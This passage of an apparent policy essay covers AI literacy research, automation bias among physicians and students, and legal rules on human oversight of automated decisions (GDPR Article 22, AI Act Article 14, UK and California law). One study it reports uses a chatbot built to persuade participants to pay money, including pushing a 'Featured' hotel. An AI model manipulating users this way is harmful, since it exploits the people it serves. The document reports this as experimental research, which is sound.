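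The union still criticizes some uses of AI despite the funding. Shen (2026), in *Will AI Help or Overwhelm Students?*, reports that Weingarten has called for restrictions on AI tools aimed at students. In September 2026 teachers' unions announced an agreement that requires Microsoft to protect student and teacher data. Merod (2026), in *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft*, describes the protections as legally enforceable and says they are available to all US school districts from 1 November.

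The sponsors' reply is weaker on what the training leaves out. Using several companies' tools keeps the academy from favouring one chatbot, but the training can still favour chatbots over other subjects. At the San Antonio workshop that Castanet describes, teachers watched AI grade classwork and turn lesson plans into podcasts. This may be useful to teachers, but it has little to do with how a bank or a benefits office makes decisions. The reply also doesn't resolve Willis's suspicion, because a company that fears regulation can benefit from an education programme without controlling its content. However, the public terms of these agreements do not show that the AI companies have this motive.

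Lund and Teel go further and say that AI literacy courses neglect power because the institutions that write them are typically the ones that build AI. Their own examples do not support this. A government department, a university and international organisations wrote the four frameworks they criticise, and none of these bodies sells AI. Industry funding may worsen the emphasis on using AI, but public bodies have produced much the same emphasis themselves.

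### Collective literacy and a Dutch algorithm register

The strongest answer to these objections is to spread the necessary abilities across different people instead of expecting every citizen to be able to defend herself. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) recommends this approach. Those affected by a decision need to know what is at stake and where to get help. Caseworkers, lawyers and other professionals need enough independent judgement not to approve everything a system suggests, and communities need places to argue about the standards. The paper adds that AI literacy is not enough unless institutions ensure that challenges have an effect.

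Most people already rely on others in this way for food safety. They cannot test a restaurant's kitchen for bacteria, but they know that inspectors exist and whom to call if a meal makes them ill. This version of literacy accepts much of Willis's argument that professionals should do the difficult work. It also reduces the unfairness that Ji describes, if a claimant with little education can reach an adviser who has more.

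A small study from the Netherlands shows what such advisers can do. Many Dutch public bodies publish algorithm registers, which list and describe the software they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined one entry in an unnamed city's register. The entry describes Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits by applying hand-written rules based on the law. According to the entry, a caseworker always makes the final decision.

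The researchers recruited eight people. Four worked for the city and two for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city. The other two were civil society representatives, a legal adviser at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and a policy adviser at the Open State Foundation. After interviewing the city's staff, the researchers drew a first map of Avola, based mainly on its entry in the register. The four outsiders discussed the entry in a first workshop, and in later three-hour sessions six participants marked what was missing or unclear on the map. The researchers then used these maps in a type of safety analysis developed for industries such as aviation. The method involves listing the harms to prevent, charting who controls whom, and identifying how each control could fail.

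The legal adviser noticed that the promise of a human in the loop left out the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and those who depart from Avola's recommendation may have to write a justification, which quality assurance staff then check. In that case, it is easier to accept the recommendation, whether or not it is right.

The civil-society staff found other gaps. The register recorded that the city had assessed Avola's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but it gave only a "yes" for each assessment, with no findings. They could not tell whether the assessments applied to the version in use or how the city handled complaints. City staff said in an interview that a complaint ends up with the caseworker responsible for the case.

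The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. They saw no evidence of violations, but they found no error rate because the city did not track one. When asked how it measured errors, the city had written that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". A citizen who had learned to ask about error rates would have found out no more than the researchers did.

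These findings concern what could go wrong. De Troya and colleagues did not watch caseworkers or interview claimants, and they did not show that Avola had wrongly denied anyone benefits. The ombudsman's staff doubted the whole exercise. One said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and they were more interested in what happened to the citizen than in how the system worked. Still, two outsiders with the right training raised questions that most claimants would probably not have thought of, and the researchers suggest that cities involve such people more in designing their registers.

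The study does not show whether institutions respond to this kind of scrutiny, since the researchers describe no change the city made to Avola as a result. The work was also slow. Examining this one program took interviews, two rounds of workshops and internal documents that the city chose to share, and the city's register lists 17 other programs in use.

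## What teaching people about AI does to their judgement

The case for AI literacy assumes that anyone who checks an automated decision, whether a caseworker, an ombudsman or a claimant's adviser, will judge it better after learning about AI. Researchers have tested this assumption with schoolchildren, online volunteers and doctors. Their results are hard to compare because they measure different things and tend to call them all literacy.

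### Four effects a course can have

A course on AI can change what people know, how much they think they know, how much they trust AI, and how well they accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Any of these can change without the others. After a course, a caseworker might pass a test on machine learning and feel confident using the agency's fraud tool, but still confirm every flag it raises. Or she might distrust the tool more and override it more often, including when it is right.

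Only the ability to tell right advice from wrong bears directly on oversight. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, calls this appropriate reliance. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, while trust is a state of mind. A caseworker who distrusts a tool may still follow it to save time, so a fall in her trust does not show that she checks more files.

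Counting correct decisions can mislead too. In the earlier example, a tool flagged 650 benefit claims, of which 160 were fraudulent and 490 honest. Four reviewers with different habits would do as follows with those flags:

| Reviewer's habit | Frauds confirmed (of 160) | Honest claims cleared (of 490) | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every flag | 160 | 0 | 25% |
| Tosses a coin | 80 | 245 | 50% |
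| Rejects every flag | 0 | 490 | 75% |
| Investigates, and is right four times in five | 128 | 392 | 80% |

If a lesson about the dangers of AI turned a reviewer who accepts every flag into one who tosses a coin, she would get twice as many decisions right, and the lesson might be judged a success in an evaluation. But she would clear fraudulent and honest claimants at the same rate, because she had not learned to tell them apart. Only the investigator can tell them apart, and the investigator's overall score is barely better than that of a reviewer who rejects every flag.

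When most of an AI's advice is right, people can raise their scores just by following it more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of trials with the plainest version and 66.9% with the richest. Both scores were below the 75% they would have achieved by accepting all the advice. With the richest version, participants were more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice.

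It is therefore better to report responses to right and wrong advice separately, as *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) does. In that study, 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model's help, and the help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong took the model's correct advice 64.3% of the time. This figure was 77% when the advice came with a source that seemed to support it, and 34% otherwise. But the rate at which physicians resisted wrong advice fell from 92% to 35% when it came with a source that seemed to support it, which the rise in average accuracy does not show.

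### What people who know more about AI do

Some studies compare people who already differ in how much they know about AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel found that people with lower AI literacy tended to be more open to using AI, which might suggest that knowledge makes people careful. However, according to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, Fernandes and colleagues found that people of all skill levels overestimated how well they had done when working with ChatGPT, and that the more AI-literate were even more overconfident. Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), found that reliance on AI varied with people's experience of it.

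These findings are compatible, since someone can be reluctant to use AI and still overrate her work when she does. But openness and overconfidence are different from accepting wrong advice, which Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) observed directly in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*. They gave 50 undergraduates 14 programming problems, each with a chatbot's suggestion, and planted errors in six of the suggestions. The students' ratings of their own AI literacy, collected beforehand, had no significant correlation with how often they accepted bad suggestions or rejected good ones. With only 50 students, though, the study could easily have missed a modest link.

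Knowledge of programming seemed to matter more. Students who rated their programming knowledge higher relied on the chatbot more appropriately overall (a correlation of 0.37, where 1 is perfect), mainly because they rejected fewer good suggestions. Programming knowledge had no significant link to accepting bad suggestions, which is the failure that worries people most about automated decisions. If the same holds for caseworkers, one who knows benefit law well may reject less of a tool's good advice but still miss many of its errors.

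Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 students at an American university. Those with higher AI literacy did not necessarily use chatbots less, but they described using them differently, for example to check a draft rather than to produce one. How much students used chatbots depended more on how useful they thought chatbots were. Hossain concludes that literacy determines the type of use, but a survey cannot show that. The students also reported their own habits, and those who know what careful use looks like may overstate how often they practise it.

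None of these studies shows what teaching causes. People who know a lot about AI usually chose to learn about it, and they may also have more education, different jobs or a greater liking for puzzles. The influence may also run the other way, since people often learn about AI by using it. When surveys rely on self-ratings, people who overrate their AI literacy will probably overrate their work too, so the two will rise together even if no course has affected either. To find out what a course does, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others, preferably at random.

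### Short lessons

In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) tested AI tutorials on 605 American adults recruited online. Some used an interactive tutorial in which they could, for instance, change the categories in a dataset and watch an AI's classifications change. Others read the same explanations in a PDF, and the rest got no tutorial. Everyone answered questions before and after about realistic cases, such as a recruiting tool that marked down women. For each case, they chose the main problem and then a remedy.

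On the topic of how datasets reflect their makers' choices, the interactive group's average score rose from 0.53 to 0.67, but the average also rose from 0.46 to 0.58 among people who had no tutorial. Across all topics, after adjustment for earlier scores, people with no tutorial finished only 0.04 below the interactive group and readers of the PDF only 0.01 below. Neither difference was statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues conclude, largely from the gains within the interactive group, that the simulations effectively improve AI literacy. Since people with no tutorial improved too, much of that gain may have come from answering similar questions twice. The tutorials may still teach something, but this experiment doesn't establish that, and its participants were not asked to judge advice from an AI.

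A role-playing lesson had clearer effects. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), participants played a language model going through its training. They guessed the next word in a sentence, imitated example answers, then picked whichever of two replies would earn a higher reward. The lesson also covered manipulation, and at one stage participants produced persuasive messages about losing weight. A comparison group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

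In this December 2025 experiment, the 141 people who took the lesson rated their AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 on average, compared with 51.4 for the 133 who watched the video. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. A chatbot then tried to persuade each participant to do one of three things: donate to the charity Save the Children, give money for no particular cause, or book a hotel it had marked "Featured".

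The lesson cut the chatbot's odds of persuading someone by 42%. If the chatbot had persuaded half of the people who watched the video, it would have persuaded about 37% of those who took the lesson, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 49%. Still, the lesson appears to have changed what people did as well as what they said about themselves.

It is less clear whether the lesson improved their judgement. The chatbot succeeded less often in all three situations, including when it was collecting for a real charity, which looks more like general resistance than an ability to spot manipulation. Fan and colleagues see signs in the amounts paid that people distinguished between the requests. Among people who paid, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity (71.81 dollars on average against 62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause (43.18 against 60.82). But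 the lesson may have changed who decided to pay, so these averages could compare different sorts of people. Charitable giving also has no correct amount, unlike a fraud flag, which is either right or wrong. Participants met the chatbot in the same session as the lesson, while the lesson's warnings about persuasion were still fresh.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned final-year school pupils to read or not read a short text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. The pupils then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time, and the text did not reduce this over-reliance.

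Telling people to be suspicious seems no better. Peters and Scharlau had participants sort geometric shapes with help from an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research centre TRR 318, reports that urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. A warning doesn't help people identify which advice is wrong. If they can't work out the answer themselves, they can only follow the AI less often, which means rejecting some good advice along with the bad.

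*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how chatbots work and fail, and practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, trying it, judging the result and improving the prompt if necessary. Two days later they worked on six science problems with a chatbot's help, on subjects the workshop had not covered. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

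The 76 pupils who had attended accepted 51.5% of the deficient prompts, compared with 66.7% among the 40 pupils who had not. When they accepted one, they were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question (59.2% against 27.9%). They were also better at judging the answers. They rated answers from good prompts as correct more often than answers from deficient ones, and this gap was wider than in the other group. This result comes closest to measuring whether pupils could tell right advice from wrong. However, to protect the pupils' privacy, the researchers did not collect the conversations, so they had to use the quality of the prompt as a proxy for the quality of the answer.

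The workshop had a small effect on final marks, which averaged 11.4 out of 20 with it and 10.3 without it. The workshop group was also slightly better at telling good prompts from deficient ones when deciding which to accept, but that difference could have been chance. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop may have taught pupils to act on their doubts more than to notice problems. That would still be useful for oversight, because a caseworker who suspects a flag is wrong but confirms it anyway protects no one.

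Which classes attended depended on the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Also, 27 pupils who went to the workshop missed the test. If they were weaker pupils, their absence made the workshop look better than it was. One result does not depend on comparing the groups. Before the exercises, the pupils filled in a questionnaire about AI, including how reliable they thought ChatGPT was and whether they knew its limits, and their answers had no relation to their marks. A ministry that evaluated its AI courses with such a questionnaire would learn very little about what pupils do when a chatbot is wrong.

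### Physicians with 20 hours of training

An hour or two of training may be too short. Between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Their paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, examines the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

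The researchers gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The physicians were free to consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and could use their usual reference works. For 22 physicians chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Three assessors who did not know which physicians had received the flawed advice graded the physicians' reasoning.

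Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice in half of their cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The second group's top diagnosis was also correct less often, by 18.3 percentage points. The loss in the cases with flawed advice may have been about twice these averages, because the other half came with sound advice. The physicians had 20 hours of training and did not have to look at the chatbot's recommendations, but its errors still affected their work.

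The trial measured how much bad advice hurt trained physicians' performance, but it can't show whether the training helped, because every physician had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points, in which case the course did a lot of good, or they might have lost 14 as well. The trial also had no group working without AI, although *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026) describes the loss as relative to "unassisted physicians".

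An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation. It enrolled 60 physicians between December 2024 and May 2025 and trained all of them before the test, so it can show how access to a chatbot affects trained physicians but not how the training itself affects them.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked possible diagnoses for a patient before and after consulting a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported being influenced more by the AI than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds but apparently couldn't tell whether their answers had improved. All the students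 had heard the lecture, so again nobody knows how they would have done without it.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in general tests, along with a percentage and a traffic light showing how reliable its advice on the current case was likely to be. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

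So training had left the physicians room to improve, and information about the specific case helped them do so. But they may not have become better at judging advice themselves. The traffic light combined the ratings of three other language models, and a physician who simply obeyed it would have avoided many of the planted errors. That physician would then depend on those models to be right when ChatGPT was wrong. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so their separate effects are unknown.

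### General lessons and practice on the system in use

A general lesson on AI can teach a caseworker that fraud tools make mistakes, and it may persuade her to ask more questions, but she also needs to know which mistakes this particular tool tends to make if she is to work out which of the 650 flags are wrong. For example, the tool might often wrongly flag people with irregular pay, because their income looks inconsistent, but nearly always be right about people who claim at two addresses. She would then do better to spend her time checking the flags on irregular earners.

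She could learn it from practice with feedback. The agency would give her old files in which it had already established the truth, let her decide whether to accept each flag, and then show her where she and the tool had gone wrong. After enough files, she might begin to recognise the tool's typical errors.

There is some evidence for this, but it is limited. The French pupils changed their behaviour after a workshop that included a lot of practice, while a text alone did not reduce over-reliance among the pupils who read one. However, the two studies also differed in many other ways, including the pupils' ages, the tasks and what counted as success. The French pupils also practised on other subjects and did not study one system's errors. The physicians with the traffic light received information about individual cases while deciding and did not have to learn anything. None of these experiments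 compared a general lesson with practice on the system in use.

Practice with feedback would also cost more than a lesson. If the agency only learns of mistakes when claimants appeal, its training files will leave out everyone who paid a debt they did not owe without appealing. To include these cases, it would have to thoroughly investigate a random sample of flagged claims, and a sample of unflagged ones too if it wanted staff to notice fraud the software missed. It would need new files whenever the supplier changed the software.

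An agency could test the alternatives by randomly assigning its caseworkers to a general course, practice on its own tool, or neither. Some months later, it would mix flags with known answers into their normal work and count how many right and wrong flags each group accepted. The delay matters because Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after two days, and Fan and colleagues tested their participants immediately. The setting also matters because a pupil working on a science problem or a physician assessing an invented patient has no queue of real claimants waiting.

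## What counts as human involvement in a decision

A caseworker who has learned to recognise a fraud-detection tool's mistakes can use that skill only if her job lets her change the outcome. An agency that promises human involvement may mean that someone approves every decision, that someone monitors the system and can stop it, or that a claimant can ask for a person to review her case afterwards. These arrangements give the person involved very different powers, and EU, UK and California laws treat them differently.

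### Four arrangements

Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example wants to involve a person in handling its 650 flagged claims. It could have a caseworker approve each flag before the agency stops a payment (a human in the loop). It could let the software stop payments by itself while an official watches the results and steps in if something looks wrong (a human on the loop). It could have a reviewer reconsider only the cases in which claimants complain. Or it could give managers or an outside body control over the system as a whole, including whether the agency uses it.

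| Arrangement | When the person acts | What she can change | What she cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each output | Before the output takes effect | The decision in front of her | The rule or model behind it |
| Monitoring with power to step in | While the system is acting | Cases she notices in time | Cases that went through before she noticed |
| Review on request | After the decision, if someone complains | The complainant's decision | Decisions about people who did not complain |
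| Control over the system | Before the agency uses it, and at any later point | The rule, the data, the threshold and whether to use the system | Mistakes that show up only in a single file |

Robodebt's main error was the rule that averaged people's income. Somebody with control over the system could have removed that rule for everyone, while someone reviewing a single file could correct only that debt. But a reviewer might discover that an employer entered the wrong year for one claimant, which a manager who sets the rules will not. An agency can use both arrangements, and probably has to if it wants to catch both kinds of error.

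### What a person's answer can change

The labels in the table are still imprecise, because two caseworkers who both approve outputs may have quite different powers. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) tried to make this difference precise in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, using ideas from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. They model the person as an "oracle", an outside source of answers that a program pauses to consult at certain points.

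A pause counts as a "real query" only if the person's answer can change which results are possible. Stopping the program does not count as a result, because a stopped program produces no output. Arrangements fall into three types according to how many real queries they contain.

In trivial monitoring, the program never asks the person for an answer, so the person can only let it finish or stop it. In an endpoint action, the program asks exactly once, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output. In an involved interaction, it asks several times, often with no limit fixed in advance, and uses each answer in its next step. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner, which might offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with her, starting with the choice of destination.

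The same distinction applies to a caseworker who can reject a fraud flag. If the agency pays the claim when she rejects the flag, she is choosing between two results, which is an endpoint action. If her rejection only sends the file back to the same software, she can delay the result but not change it, which is trivial monitoring even if her screen shows the same two buttons. The Australian assessment system described earlier would also be trivial monitoring, because a reviewer can reportedly order only a fresh assessment by the same software.

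In an involved interaction, the software might ask a caseworker whether the claimant's pay was irregular, then which of two conflicting records to trust, and recalculate after each answer. The agency could not, in practice, replace these questions with a single choice at the end, because 20 yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, too many for anyone to choose from sensibly. The questions also show the caseworker some of how the software reached its result.

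Chiodo and colleagues therefore prefer involved interaction and want the law to encourage it. They acknowledge that the person may get tired, that many small answers may hardly affect the output, and that it becomes harder to tell whether the person or the program caused a mistake. Their argument is theoretical and supports a claim only about what a person could change, since they did not test whether people catch more errors this way.

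A person can have the power to override an automated system but too little time to use it, as happened in a fatal crash in March 2018. A self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel to brake or steer if needed. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, and the software warned her only 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react.

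### Green's survey of 41 policies

Most laws and policies are much less precise about what the person must be able to do. Green collected 41 documents with rules or guidance on human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by the principle each emphasised.

| Approach | Documents | Type of document | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | All passed or proposed laws | Article 22 of the EU's data protection law |
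| Stress human discretion | 14 | 1 law, 3 pieces of guidance, 10 documents about American risk assessments | A court ruling that judges may consider a risk score if they use their own discretion |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 passed or proposed laws, 5 pieces of guidance | A Washington State law on government use of facial recognition |

These numbers do not show how common each approach was worldwide. Green found the documents through searches, academic articles and news stories, and he deliberately included papers about two controversial kinds of American risk assessment. Those papers make up ten of the 14 documents on discretion.

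The laws on solely automated decisions vary in strictness. Kenya and Argentina, for example, prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil allows them but protects the people they affect. Twelve of the laws explicitly let an affected person request human review. Green objects that an organisation can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who does very little.

The documents on discretion mostly reassure the public that nobody has to follow the software's output. Northpointe developed COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, and wrote that staff should be encouraged to override its score where appropriate. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use such scores in sentencing because the judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. This freedom is enough for what Chiodo and colleagues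 call an endpoint action, but it does not show whether the judge considered departing from the score.

None of the documents that call for meaningful input defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green found three conditions that recur in them. The reviewer must understand how the system works, have the competence and authority to disagree with it, and weigh its output against everything else relevant to the case.

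Since 2022, legislators have put more of these conditions into binding law. The EU's AI Act, still a proposal when Green counted it, became law in 2024 and lists what an overseer must be able to do. The UK put the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into a statute in 2025, and in September 2026 California passed a law requiring a person to corroborate some automated decisions about workers. Courts also began to decide how much human involvement the older European rule requires.

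### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. A refused loan or benefit would normally qualify, but a film recommendation would not. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't know about it.

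An organisation may make a solely automated decision only if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Human review therefore has two functions. Review before a decision helps determine whether the decision is solely automated, and if it is, review afterwards is one of the things the organisation may have to provide. *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains this distinction in the British version of these rules.

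This gives organisations an odd incentive to add enough human involvement to take a decision outside Article 22. An agency that does so no longer needs an exception, and the claimant loses the article's protection, including its right to human intervention, though she may still have an ordinary right of appeal. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) quotes the researcher Ben Wagner, who used the term "quasi-automation" for processes that include people only as a rubber stamp.

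In 2018 a group of European data protection authorities said that oversight had to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office made the same point about rubber-stamping in 2020. Both statements were guidance. In 2023 two courts applied the rule itself to companies that said people were making the decisions.

The Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, on 7 December 2023. A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it told her the score and the general method but withheld the weight of each factor. SCHUFA argued that it had not decided anything, because it only supplied a probability and the lender chose what to do with it.

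The Court of Justice disagreed and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, lenders refused almost all consumer loan applicants who had low scores. The Court of Justice reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap. The agency would not be covered because it had not refused the loan, and the lender could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

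Chiodo and colleagues interpret the case as one where a person had an endpoint action on paper but in practice did no more than trivial monitoring. They suggest that SCHUFA could have avoided breaching Article 22 with a more interactive design. This goes further than the judgment. The Court of Justice did not examine how the lender's staff worked, and it did not find that SCHUFA had broken the law, because it left the German court to decide whether an exception applied. It looked at how much the outcome depended on the score, and a loan officer could answer 20 questions about an applicant and still refuse everyone with a low score.

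The judgment also leaves "strongly" undefined. A bank that refuses everyone below a certain score clearly meets the test. It is less clear whether a bank meets it if it decides 70% of cases by score and its loan officers debate the rest. National courts will have to settle this.

The other case concerned Uber drivers in the UK and Portugal, who sued in the Netherlands because the company's European headquarters are there. Uber had closed their accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It said a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021. But in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic for several of the drivers, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the team had, and because nobody had spoken to the drivers in person.

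In SCHUFA the question was how much weight an organisation gives to a score, while in the Uber case it was what the reviewers did and whether the company could prove it. An organisation that wants to stay outside Article 22 would be wise to prepare for both questions by recording how often its reviewers depart from the system's output and what they looked at.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. One change would have made clear that a company can rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the fact that a draft from the Council of the EU appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure.

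The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Neither Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) nor Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists Article 22 among the position's GDPR changes. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the European Parliament must agree its own position before negotiations begin. Article 22 could still change in those talks, but for now its original wording applies.

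### The UK's separate path

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging whether there is meaningful involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person.

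This definition makes it harder to avoid the rules through token human approval, but the rules are less strict than before. An organisation no longer needs an exception to make most solely automated decisions. It must tell people about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health, race or religion.

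When the House of Lords debated the bill, Clement-Jones (2025), a Liberal Democrat peer, objected that it would weaken protection against decisions based on postcode, nationality or sex and that individuals would have to enforce their own rights. The second change is more serious. A claimant refused by software in an EU country can argue that the agency was not allowed to leave the decision to software. In the UK, she will usually have to find out about the decision, ask for a person to review it and rely on that person to review it well.

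The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* warned that a government could use this power to relax the restrictions for technologies that people cannot influence in practice. A parliamentary committee now wants ministers to use it to tighten the restrictions.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026) reported evidence of AI systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" is not enough for meaningful involvement. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, it wants the government to put this into regulations and to ensure that people receive enough information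 to challenge a decision effectively.

The Information Commissioner's Office had already said much the same about rubber-stamping, so such a regulation would mainly make the point binding. The committee's description of a good reviewer is more demanding. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises it as saying that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs real permission to act on that view and enough time to do so.

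Many existing arrangements would have trouble meeting that standard. A caseworker who opens a file and sees "73% chance of fraud" at the top gets the system's estimate before forming her own view. Regulations could require her to read the file before she sees the score, but the committee has no power to make them. Privacy International, a campaign group, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline for the government's response has passed without any commitments.

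### Article 14 of the AI Act

The test in data protection law is whether a person was really involved in a decision. The human oversight rule in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, policing, credit scoring and public benefits.

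The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

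The list covers both a human in the loop, who can override a single output, and a human on the loop, who can stop the system. Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring alone could hardly be "effective" oversight, and the list's inclusion of the ability to override an output supports their view. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the Act also requires two competent people to each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, for instance in law enforcement.

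Good design is not enough if the organisation using the system gives oversight to someone with no time or training. Article 26(2) therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles make compulsory most of the conditions that Green found in the earlier guidance on meaningful input.

Article 14 requires a provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but it sets no standard for results, such as a limit on how many wrong outputs an overseer may accept. A hospital could probably meet much of Article 14 even if its reviewers handled a chatbot's errors no better than the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

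The 2026 amendments also postponed the rules, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act's definition of AI probably excludes rule-based systems like Robodebt, so Article 14 would not have governed that scheme even if it had been in force. Article 22 of the GDPR can cover rule-based systems, since a decision made by a simple rule can also be solely automated.

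### California's SB 947

California's new law is narrower but more concrete, covering employers who use software to discipline or dismiss workers. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it will apply from 1 July 2027. He had vetoed an earlier bill in 2025, objecting that it would require notices even for innocuous tools.

Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

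The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output. The notice must name a person the worker can contact, and the worker can ask for a description of her data that the system used. An employer that doesn't rely primarily on a system has none of these duties.

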